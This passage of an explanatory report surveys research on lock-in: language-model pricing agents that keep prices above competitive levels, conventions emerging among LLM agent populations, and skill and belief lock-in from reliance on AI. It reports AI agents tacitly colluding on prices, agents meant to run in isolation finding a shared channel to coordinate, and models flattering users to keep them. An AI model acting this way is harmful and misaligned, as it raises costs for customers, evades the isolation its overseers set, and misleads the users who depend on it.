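| A larger patient model and a smaller one | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
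| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in patience and data cut the excess in prices by more than half. A difference in model size hardly changed it, and the larger model led while the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues did not try to identify why prices were high, so their results show how fragile the high prices were but not whether either model was enforcing them.

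Using models from different companies may not by itself bring prices down. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When all four sellers used Claude models, they gained 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Sellers using Gemini models gained 72%, and those using DeepSeek models gained 24%. Sellers using GPT models gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

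On average, markets that mixed models from different companies were about as profitable for sellers as markets that did not. Profits depended on which models were present. Gemini opened with high prices and pulled the others' prices up, so markets that included it were more profitable than the other models' results alone would suggest. Claude had the opposite effect because it opened with lower prices and followed its rivals down. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling.

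Gemini's partners gained more from its high prices than Gemini did, because they charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. High prices lasted in these markets even though Gemini, which did the most to raise them, seldom punished other sellers.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce because companies rarely reveal what pricing software they use. The best-known study, by Assad and co-authors (2024), looked at petrol stations in Germany. As Lee summarises it, profit margins rose where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

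If the software only helped a station predict demand or save labour, the station should have gained whether or not its neighbour used it too. Stations gained only when both used the software, which suggests that the gain came from how the two programs respond to each other.

The study does not show why margins were higher at stations that adopted pricing software. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, settled into a pattern that neither tested by undercutting the other, or followed simple rules. Lee cites research by Brown and MacKay in which one seller's faster pricing software raised prices for every seller, so prices can rise without any program learning to collude. The stations that adopted software may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their margins. To find out whether anything enforces the higher margins, someone would need to make a station cut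 its price for no commercial reason and see how its neighbour responds, or obtain the software and run the same test in a simulation.

### High prices are not an agreement

Drivers who pay too much for petrol lose the same amount whatever keeps the price up, but the cause matters in law. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities typically act against explicit agreements between competitors. Nobody instructed the pricing programs in their study to collude, and the programs exchanged no messages, so they left no trace of an agreement. High prices alone are therefore not enough to prove a violation.

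Proof that pricing programs punish each other would strengthen the economic case that sellers were colluding, but it would not by itself establish an agreement, because two programs can learn to do this without contact between their owners. Without that proof, the case is weaker still. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that programs with no enforcement rule fit poorly into legal categories built around agreements, even though customers still pay the higher price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal implications.

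Authorities can sometimes act on the conditions that help sellers coordinate. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, as one aimed at information sharing between competitors. Their experiment gives some support to that approach, since unequal access to data cut the excess from 22% to 7%.

The right remedy depends on what keeps prices high. If programs punish price cuts, a regulator has to prevent the punishment or make it ineffective. If they have only learned strategies suited to one particular rival, a new competitor or forced retraining could bring prices down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend disrupting the pairings, but programs that keep learning can rebuild high prices with a new rival, so the effect of a single disruption might not last.

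Garra compared three remedies for high prices set by language models. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging the sellers expected damages that grew with their prices brought prices close to that level. The strongest remedy was a third seller that entered the market at random and competed actively, which pushed prices below the benchmark for a market with such an entrant. These were simulations with a single model, but the ranking is what one would expect if the model responded more to profit than to instructions.

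Authorities can at least examine a program more easily than an executive. Calvano and colleagues suggest that they could demand a company's pricing software and run it in a replica of its market. The two audits show that the test should include more than one forced price cut. It should also pair the program with unfamiliar rivals and calculate the best way to cheat against it. The software should be tested as the company runs it, because the same language model can keep prices high or compete them down depending on the information it receives and how often it sets a price.

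## Conventions among AI agents and what it takes to overturn them

When two sellers use pricing programs, both earn more if the market settles on a high price. In other situations, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, people gain only by making the same choice. A convention is a shared way of acting that won out over others that would have worked equally well. AI agents form conventions too. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to run in isolation but found a shared channel, and within hours had conventions for communicating and coordinating.

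### How one word wins

Researchers study conventions with the naming game. Agents meet in pairs, and each picks a word from the same short list without seeing the other's pick. If the words match, both agents gain, typically 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings, sees no statistics about the group and earns nothing extra if everyone agrees.

Suppose four agents choose between two words, Q and M. Each agent remembers three meetings, picks the word its partners used most often in them, and breaks a tie by copying its latest partner. An agent with no memories picks at random.

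| Meeting | Agents | Words picked | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q and M | No |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | M and M | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | M and M | Yes |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | Q and M | No |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | M and M | Yes |
| 6 | 4 and 1 | Q and M | No |

M is now the most common word in every agent's memory, so all four will pick M from here on. None of them was trying to spread M, and three of them picked Q at some point. If agents 3 and 4 had both started with Q, the same six meetings would have led all four to settle on Q.

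A large group behaves like the managers who ask three users which technology they have. If 60% of agents say M, the share saying M rises each time the agents refill their memories, to about 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8%. An agent that then tries Q alone loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, a difference of 150 points.

Full agreement resembles the absorbing barrier in Arthur's model, because nothing in the game leads away from it. But unlike the leader's advantage in that model, it doesn't strengthen over time, because each agent can hold only three memories, and once all three are of M, further agreement adds nothing.

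### What groups of language models settled on

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models make the choices. Each group had 24 agents running the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. At each meeting, an agent received the rules, a record of its last five meetings and a list of ten letters to choose from. The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a group.

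For all four models, groups of agents came to agree on a single letter. Groups using three of the models agreed by the fifteenth round, and those using Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed, and so did groups that chose among 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models, even though interchangeable letters should win about equally often. List order can't explain this, because the researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting. Individual preference can't fully explain it either, because Claude and Llama 2 agents with empty memories picked the ten letters about evenly, yet their groups still favoured particular ones.

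A version with only the letters Q and M shows where the bias came from. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, almost an even split. After a match they nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's. The bias toward M appeared after two mismatches in a row. Agents that had played M and then Q, and had just seen a partner play M, chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting M had 56% of picks, and feedback between agents could then increase that share until M became the convention. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this bias.

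Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words given each possible memory. This let them simulate groups far too large to run with live models. Interaction sometimes strengthened a single agent's leaning and sometimes reversed it. For example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay".

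Chance mattered less as groups grew. In one set of GPT-4o groups, the favoured word won 63% of runs at the smallest size and every run at the largest. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Because rerunning the process would produce the same word, a large group of identical agents can lock in without much path dependence, like Arthur's market when tastes are slightly uneven.

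Which agents can meet also affects which convention wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he". Every run ended on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but on "he" when each agent had only four fixed partners. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

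Some networks never reach a single convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. In networks made of tight clusters, partners matched about 90% of the time, but several letters survived because different clusters settled on different ones. Agents that linked separate clusters had the most mismatches. Longer memories let more letters survive, because agents held on to outdated or conflicting experience.

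Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested what rule the agents seemed to follow, and found that a rule that predicts the partner's word from partners' recent picks fitted better than one that repeats whatever has worked best. The rule in the four-agent example is of the first type, so it is a reasonable simplification of what these models do.

### Whether the models already knew the game

The large scientific literature on the naming game is probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply have reproduced a known result. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Many, though fewer, predicted that the players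 would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the experiment's code trimmed an agent's list of words after a match, which mechanically made agreement more likely.

In the published *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that trimming is a standard rule of the game that explains why two partners stay on a word, but not how pairs that have settled on different words come to agree. They also asked models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. If agents had followed the models' advice to stick to the first word that worked, different pairs would have locked in to different words and the group would never have agreed.

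Recall also has trouble explaining why each model has its own favourites, or why groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had settled on one letter spontaneously abandoned it for another. The reply is convincing about which word wins but weaker on why the agents agree at all, because a model that had learned in training to match its partners would also bring a group into agreement. Whether the agents learned to match in training matters a great deal to anyone using them as stand-ins for people, but less for lock-in, since the feedback between agents works the same way in either case.

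A separate test suggests that agents agree partly because they are alike. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with 12 openly available models, ten of which usually formed a convention. At first every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth agreed in only two runs out of three. Identical agents tend to start with the same favourites, so they have fewer differences to resolve.

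The results also depended on details that should not matter. Groups running the small model Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table.

### How many dissenters a convention can withstand

To test how stable a convention is, researchers start with a group that has fully agreed on one word and add committed agents, which always say a different word. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the group switch to the new word.

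The rule from the four-agent example shows why there is a threshold. Let p be the share of a large group that always says Q, and s the chance that an agent's next partner says Q. The other agents remember three meetings and follow the majority, so the group can come to rest only where

s = p + (1 − p)(3s² − 2s³).

If p is 10%, the convention holds, and the group settles with about 7% of the ordinary agents saying Q at any time because some memories happen to contain two Qs. Once p passes one ninth, or about 11%, the only solution is s = 1, and everyone ends up saying Q. With memories of five meetings, the threshold is about 16.5%, because a longer memory is less likely to fill with the new word by chance.

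If the committed agents then left, the group would keep saying Q, because every agent's memory would be full of it. This is hysteresis, meaning that the conditions needed to undo a change differ from those that produced it.

In a laboratory experiment with groups of people, Centola and colleagues found that the threshold for overturning a convention was a committed minority of about 25%. Among language models, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the threshold ranged widely, from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, seven models abandoned the convention when the committed share was between 20% and 40%, and two kept it even at 40%, the largest share tested.

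The threshold depends on the rival word as well as the model. Flint and colleagues (2026) measured it for every pair in a set of emotion words. In groups running a DeepSeek model, 3% committed agents could switch the group from one word to another, but switching it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. Groups abandoned one word without any committed agents, and no number of them could restore it. Similarly, users may keep a default search engine when the alternative is unfamiliar but switch when it is familiar.

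The threshold for overturning a convention also depends on how well connected the committed agents are. Passaro and colleagues studied groups of 10,000 in which a few agents had many connections and most had few. The median threshold was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were chosen at random and 35% when they were the least connected.

Much of this difference disappears when we count meetings instead of agents. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, against an average of 8.6, so they filled about 16% of the places in meetings. The least-connected 35% had about four links each and also filled about 16%. The medians pool very different models and words, so the match is rough, but it suggests that a convention's survival depends mainly on how often agents encounter dissent.

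All these figures also depend on how long the researchers waited. For most models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds. Shymanski, Springer and Sen simulated simple agents with committed agents moving among them (*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, 2026). In many set-ups the old convention always fell eventually, so a convention that survives a short test may just be falling slowly.

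### Why nothing guards the convention

In *The emergence of consensus*, a primer on such models, Baronchelli observes that most of them treat agreement as permanent once a group reaches it, although real agreement is often fragile. In the naming game, a convention can be stable even though no agent defends it. An agent that meets a dissenter loses 50 points and doesn't try to correct the dissenter. If anything, it becomes more likely to copy the dissenter's word. The convention survives a few dissenters because the agent's next partners will probably use the old word, and those encounters will outweigh the odd one in its memory.

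Nor is any agent aware of the group's agreement. The prompt doesn't mention a group, and the models that Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned all answered as if they had one opponent. Like the marble in the bowl, the convention maintains itself by returning after a small disturbance, but nothing in the group looks for departures, and no agent gives up points to reverse them.

Sanctions could change this. Shymanski and colleagues distinguish conventions, which can persist through coordination alone, from norms, which social pressure or the threat of punishment reinforces. An agent that gave up points to penalise a dissenter would be acting like a seller that answers a rival's price cut with a costly cut of its own. But each agent would prefer that the others give up points to punish dissenters, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes of a similar game.

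*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) came closest to testing a group that reacts to deviants. Its 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent received 10 tokens a round and could put any number into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. An agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it put in, so it did best by keeping its tokens, although the group did best if everyone contributed. After each round the agents rated one another, and the ratings affected who played with whom. Agents with poor enough ratings were permanently excluded.

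Agents that gave less than their groupmates got worse ratings, so the ratings did target departures from the group's behavior. But the ratings barely changed what low contributors gave in the next round, and the group excluded fewer than 1% of agents. Letting agents talk before they chose had an effect nearly six times as large.

The researchers then replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers that thought the proper contribution was half the usual level. When they did so after 20 rounds, the newcomers had almost caught up with the others five rounds later. When they did so after only 10 rounds, part of the gap remained. Unlike in the game with three memories, the group seems to have become more resilient with age, perhaps because its agents kept a summary of all earlier rounds.

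This recovery isn't good evidence of a defence. The newcomers were free to change their minds, unlike committed agents, and recovery was strongest where agents could talk. The agents gave up nothing by rating and talking, and the researchers had built the system that turned ratings into exclusion.

In another public goods game, Bin Tareaf let agents spend one point to take three from another agent as punishment. Human groups usually contribute more when they have this option. Among nine models that allowed a comparison, four contributed less by the final round, in one case by 53% of the points each agent received. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

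Evidence from outside the laboratory is similarly mixed. In February 2026, automated posts in a fixed format flooded Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, making up 96% of everything published on one day. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents complained about this departure from normal posting in 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed the posts. But *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that agents whose posts were challenged returned to the discussion in only 1.2% of cases. Its controlled test suggests that the agents can write a suitable correction, but that the way the forum runs them keeps them from returning.

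Designers can also supply the enforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the prompt states the rules, and agents can report one another for breaking them. In the simplest version, the system removes any agent that another reports, and the removed agent earns nothing more. Such a group could defend an outcome, but only because its designers gave it rules and a way to punish agents for breaking them.

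None of these experiments found agents that defended a convention without being told to, gave up some of their own payoff to do so, and succeeded. A direct test would let agents in the naming game give up some payoff to penalise a partner who says a different word. The convention would count as defended if this raised the critical mass needed to overturn it, and if agents penalised dissenters more than partners who mismatched for other reasons, such as a random error.

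### What the experiments leave out

Many of the models are old or small. Bin Tareaf ran all 12 on a single consumer graphics card, and Flint Ashery and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) used some newer models, including GPT-5 mini, to measure how strongly the majority's opinion pulls on an agent in groups of 20 to 500. The pull stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. Because the study measured opinions, it is only limited evidence of how many committed agents a newer model's conventions would withstand.

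Nearly every group also consisted of copies of one model. Copies share the same leanings, which speeds up agreement and makes the winning word predictable. A group that mixed several companies' models might agree more slowly, and its thresholds could differ from those of any single model. Flint and colleagues (2026) add that when users of an agent network switch to a new model, previously stable conventions could weaken, even if nobody meant to change them.

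An agent that changes its word in the naming game faces only a few mismatches. But a company whose agents have agreed on a file format will also have written programs that read it, and somebody would have to rewrite them if the format changed. The naming game leaves out these switching costs, so its thresholds probably understate how hard it would be to change a convention that other software depends on.

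## People's reliance on AI: lost skills and shared beliefs

Agents in the naming game can return to an old word whenever their partners do, but a person who goes back to working without AI may have lost the skill. Someone who lets AI draft every letter gets less practice at writing, writes worse without help, and so has more reason to use AI for the next letter. In several models published in 2026, this feedback can make widespread reliance on AI hard to undo. Beliefs are subject to a second feedback loop, because people learn from AI models that learned from people.

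### Losing a skill and getting it back

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a large group of people who do the same task, either alone or with AI. Each person has a skill between 0 and 1. Working alone earns a payoff equal to the person's skill, while working with AI earns everyone the same fixed payoff, b. Skill drifts towards 1 while people work alone and towards 0 while they use AI.

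From time to time, each person looks at someone else in the group. If the two work differently, the first may copy the second, with a probability of

½ + 0.4 × (the other person's payoff − their own payoff).

People compare only what they earn now. An AI user who copies a successful expert adopts the expert's way of working but doesn't gain the expert's skill.

Lambiotte suggests imagining that people reconsider about once a week, in which case skills adapt over about five weeks. Someone who starts with no skill and works alone then reaches a skill level of 0.63 after five weeks and 0.86 after ten.

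The group can settle in one of two states. Either everyone is an expert who works alone, or everyone uses AI and has lost the skill. Suppose expert work earns 1 and AI-assisted work earns b. If b is 0.6, a person who tries AI in a group of experts earns less than the others, so the habit doesn't spread. AI takes over a group of experts only if b is above 1.

Suppose everyone relies on AI and one person gives it up. That person earns nothing at first, while the others earn 0.6, so the chance of going back to AI at the first review is about 74%. The chance falls as skill returns, but only about one such person in twenty lasts five weeks. Before going back, these people have an average skill of 0.26, and each persuades an average of about 0.57 others to give up AI. Those others also earn nothing at first. Working without AI therefore dies out, although everyone would eventually earn 1 instead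 of 0.6 if they all kept practising.

Working alone spreads only if each person who tries it leads more than one other person to do the same, which happens when their average skill while working alone is higher than b, the payoff from AI. With these settings, that requires b to be below 0.32. So experts adopt AI only if b is above 1, but a group that depends on AI goes back to working alone only if b falls below 0.32. The loss of skill causes this hysteresis. If skills never eroded, both thresholds would be 1.

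Whether a group can return depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, the return threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed at which they lose skill changes neither threshold, but it affects how easily a mixed group tips into full reliance. When b is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, a group tips once about 71% of its members use AI if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them, and once 48% do if skills erode twice as fast.

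The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte simulated groups in which 70% of people used AI and the average skill was 0.6. Some groups went back to working alone and others became fully reliant on AI. The skill of people who still worked alone had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the skill of AI users, which was fading and would help only if they switched to working alone. A survey that measured only AI use and average skill would miss this difference.

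The lock-in depends on people not looking ahead. Someone who gave up AI when b was 0.6 and kept working without it would earn more than 0.6 after about five weeks, and would recover all the lost earnings after about eleven. A patient person with savings would do this. Lambiotte mentions forward-looking decisions as a possible extension, and they would probably weaken the lock-in. They would help less in a job with weekly targets, where an employer may not accept five weeks of poor work.

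### Four months of cheap AI

To study what happens when the payoff from AI changes, Lambiotte lets people occasionally try one of the two ways of working at random. If they do this in 2% of their reviews, the thresholds move closer together, to 0.82 for adoption and 0.48 for return.

In the main example, b starts at 0.6 and most people work alone. It then rises to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later returns to 0.6. When the rise lasted 15 weeks, all 20 simulated groups went back to working mostly alone. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30% of them stayed reliant on AI, and at 17 weeks all of them did. Temporary subsidies in Arthur's model have a similar tipping point.

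The faster skills erode, the less time this takes. The critical length of the cheap period ranged from 37 weeks down to 11 across the erosion speeds Lambiotte tried. These figures are not forecasts, because Lambiotte did not fit the model to data.

### When everyone's work looks alike

Widespread use of AI can also make it less appealing. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people again choose between working alone and using AI, but AI-assisted work loses value as more people use similar tools. A well-written slogan, for example, is worth less if it resembles everyone else's. This negative feedback opposes the loss of skill. If it is stronger, the group doesn't lock in, and some people keep working alone while others use AI.

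Frigerio and colleagues first assumed that people who work alone have only the average skill of the whole group. Under that assumption, the group switched to AI when its basic benefit rose to about 0.93 and switched back only when the benefit fell to about 0.33. When they tracked each person's skill, and skills adapted about as fast as people changed their way of working, the thresholds were 0.96 and 0.79. In this version, people who work alone keep their skill while others lose theirs, so they keep doing well and others have a reason to copy them.

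Frigerio and colleagues also found that making AI's output more varied can make reliance harder to reverse. In their example, more varied output cut the penalty for similarity from 0.25 to 0.10. This lowered the adoption threshold only from 0.96 to 0.95, but it lowered the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65. Similarity does little harm when few people use AI and a lot when everyone does, so reducing it mainly helps AI keep the users it already has. They don't conclude that AI output should be less varied, since the calculation leaves out the other benefits of variety.

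Reducing lock-in can also increase inequality in skill. If people seldom switch between working with and without AI, those who work without it stay skilled, and the group can more easily return to working without it. But the group may then split into experts and people who can do little without AI, with the same average skill as a group in which everyone is moderately skilled.

### Delegating without checking

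In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes the choice of whether to check AI's answers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not checking but everyone is worse off when nobody checks. People who check produce less than colleagues who don't, and still suffer from those colleagues' errors. Careful people then stop checking so as not to fall behind, which Hila calls delegation lock-in.

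Hila adapts the payoff from Arthur's model, in which each earlier buyer makes a technology more attractive. The payoff from delegating to AI when n people already do it is

quality ÷ effort + r × n,

where r is the gain from doing what others do, and quality falls as more people delegate and errors spread.

Hila gives no numbers, but an example shows how a rising payoff can hide falling quality. Suppose delegating takes half a unit of effort, quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.1 for each user, and r is 0.3. The first person to delegate gets a payoff of 20. After 50 people have delegated, quality has fallen to 5, but the next person gets 25. Each new user therefore has more reason to delegate than the last, even though quality keeps falling.

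Without the gain from doing what others do, the payoff in this example would fall from 20 to 10, and people would start checking again. The argument therefore depends on the size of that gain, which Hila doesn't estimate. AI models mostly lack direct network effects, so the gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as employers who base everyone's targets on the fastest workers.

### What researchers have measured

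Most tests of the loop's first step, in which using AI leaves people with less skill, have lasted minutes or weeks. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews these experiments. The table shows how people did without AI after a period of using it. The percentages for the fraction problems come from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which describes the same experiments.

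| People | Use of AI | Results without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adults solving fraction problems | About ten minutes | Solved 57%, against 73% for people who never had AI |
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students | Practice with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor | Exam results 17% lower than for students without it |
| 52 software developers | Learning a new library | About 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| 133 patent lawyers | Three months of drafting | Senior lawyers did better; juniors gained nothing on average |
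| Undergraduates | Studying with an ordinary AI assistant | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, still visible a week later |

People are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes, so the first result probably has more to do with motivation or the surprise of losing help than with lost skill. The students and developers mostly failed to learn something new, rather than losing a skill they already had. The way people used AI also mattered. A version of the high-school tutor that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

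The models assume that experts lose skill, and the most direct evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that points out possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

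Doctors have challenged this result, objecting that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how often growths are found, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. Afterwards, they did about as well as they had before using it, when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

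The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a small loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. Most of the Norwegian doctors had done only about a hundred examinations with the software, so years of use could have a larger effect.

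Some evidence supports the next step of the loop, in which lower skill makes AI more attractive. When a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, the least skilled resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. But agents kept part of their gains when the assistant went down, which suggests they had learned from it.

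None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether losing skill made them use AI more. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which models how employers could preserve workers' skills, suggests testing the same workers repeatedly on tasks without AI. The results would show how fast skills erode after heavy reliance and how fast people learn from hands-on work. Lambiotte's model needs both rates to predict whether a particular profession could go back. For now, the lock-in is theoretical, and the loss of skill it depends on is established only for some tasks and over short periods.

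### Hearing one's own opinion back

The second loop can lock people into a belief even if they keep collecting evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error, and tells an AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and gives everyone the result, which each person combines with their own measurements.

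The people's one mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report a more confident belief, which the AI passes on to everyone else.

Whether this does lasting harm depends on trust, meaning how much weight one party gives to another's stated confidence. Trust of 1 takes it at face value, and trust of 0.1 counts it for a tenth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the true value if

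number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

is greater than 1. If the product is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the true value in the end.

With one AI and 100 people, the product passes 1 when both kinds of trust are above 0.1. At a trust of 0.1, one unit of confidence from one person adds 0.1 to the AI's confidence, which adds 0.01 to the confidence of each of the 100 people, or 1 unit in total. If both kinds of trust are 0.2, the unit comes back as 4, and after five trips it is 1,024. New measurements carry only their own weight when they arrive, while earlier ones have already been multiplied, so the earliest ones determine what the group believes. The people become more and more certain of a value that isn't quite right.

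Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it assumes that the AI's trust in each person stays the same however many people there are. If the AI averaged the 100 reports, giving each a weight of 0.01, the product would equal the people's trust in the AI. The group would then lock in only if people trusted the AI's answer more than their own. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each person's view less weight in a larger group.

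The theorem also doesn't show that the error is large. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 early measurements is typically about a tenth as far from the truth as a single measurement. The harm would be much greater if everyone's early evidence were wrong in the same direction, as can happen when people read the same news. The model also leaves out fact-checking and the AI's information from other sources, both of which could pull the group back towards the truth.

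### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents running OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano. In each simulation, the agents held opinions on one of four disputed questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority, which was the same model summarising the agents' opinions, and then revised their views. On all four questions, opinions moved to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

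The agents came to agree, but this doesn't show that they came to believe something false, because the questions have no agreed answers. The researchers also told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence. Groups of identical models often settle on one option anyway, as in the naming game, so people might behave differently.

The test on real users covers nearly 838,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts that people mentioned, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If people and models reinforce each other's ideas, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each new version of the model, because the new version has learned from more recent human writing.

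Over the year as a whole, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The results for new versions were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the website changed versions. For the last date, the other measures gave mostly insignificant results, and one pointed upward.

The effect on individual users was small. Qiu and colleagues studied the most active 1% of users, adjusting for differences between them and for the passage of time. Variety was lower after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. On those two, each new version was associated with a drop of about a seventh of the residual standard deviation, which measures the variation the analysis left unexplained.

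The drop in variety may have other explanations. A new version is better at some tasks, so people may bring it different questions. Other events around the same dates could have changed what people asked about. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain of the cause, and they recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users.

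Even a real drop in variety would be only an early sign of lock-in. People might mention fewer subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for, while their opinions still differ as much as before. The data can't show whether people's beliefs became harder to change, which is the main claim of the hypothesis.

### Who would keep people reliant

Both loops continue without anyone maintaining them. In Lambiotte's model, people who give up AI return to it because they lack the skill to do well without it. In the belief model, new evidence has little effect because the group is already too confident.

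AI suppliers do have a motive to encourage reliance. Hila argues that they profit from more use, and that confident, agreeable answers can win users more easily than answers that are easy to check. Riva and colleagues cite research in which language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and users trusted the more flattering models more. Flattery could keep people using AI, but it isn't a defence in the sense used here, because every user gets it, whether or not they are thinking of leaving.

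A supplier could also create reliance on purpose by selling AI cheaply for a few months and then raising the price. In Lambiotte's example with a 2% chance of random trials, the supplier could raise prices until AI's payoff fell to 0.48 before the group went back to working alone. But people who have lost a skill depend on AI in general, not on one company's AI, so rivals would share the benefit without having paid for the discount. The strategy therefore makes more sense for a supplier with few rivals, or one whose customers find it hard to switch.

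Colleagues and employers can also keep a group at its current level of reliance on AI, even if that reliance is only partial. Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, models doctors who let AI write up their consultations but don't reorganise their clinics to see more patients. Reorganising is worthwhile only if enough colleagues do it too. Doctors may also doubt that their hospital will share the gains, and norms among colleagues can discourage anyone from going first. Employers and professional bodies could instead limit reliance by requiring people to check AI's work or to practise without it.

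A better sign of defence would be a supplier that noticed when people used AI less and acted to win them back. None of these studies looked for that. Researchers could ask some users to do part of their work without AI for a month and record any discounts, reminders or changes in the chatbot's behaviour. They could then compare these users with people who use AI less for an unrelated reason, such as a holiday.

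## Arguments that AI could entrench whole economies and governments

The largest claims about AI and lock-in depend on the difference between a company's power and a government's. Google could defend its position in search only by paying companies that were free to refuse, while a government can pass laws that everyone in its territory has to obey. In these arguments, whoever gains power from AI also gets to shape the rules, until nobody else can change them.

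### Why politics is harder to leave than a market

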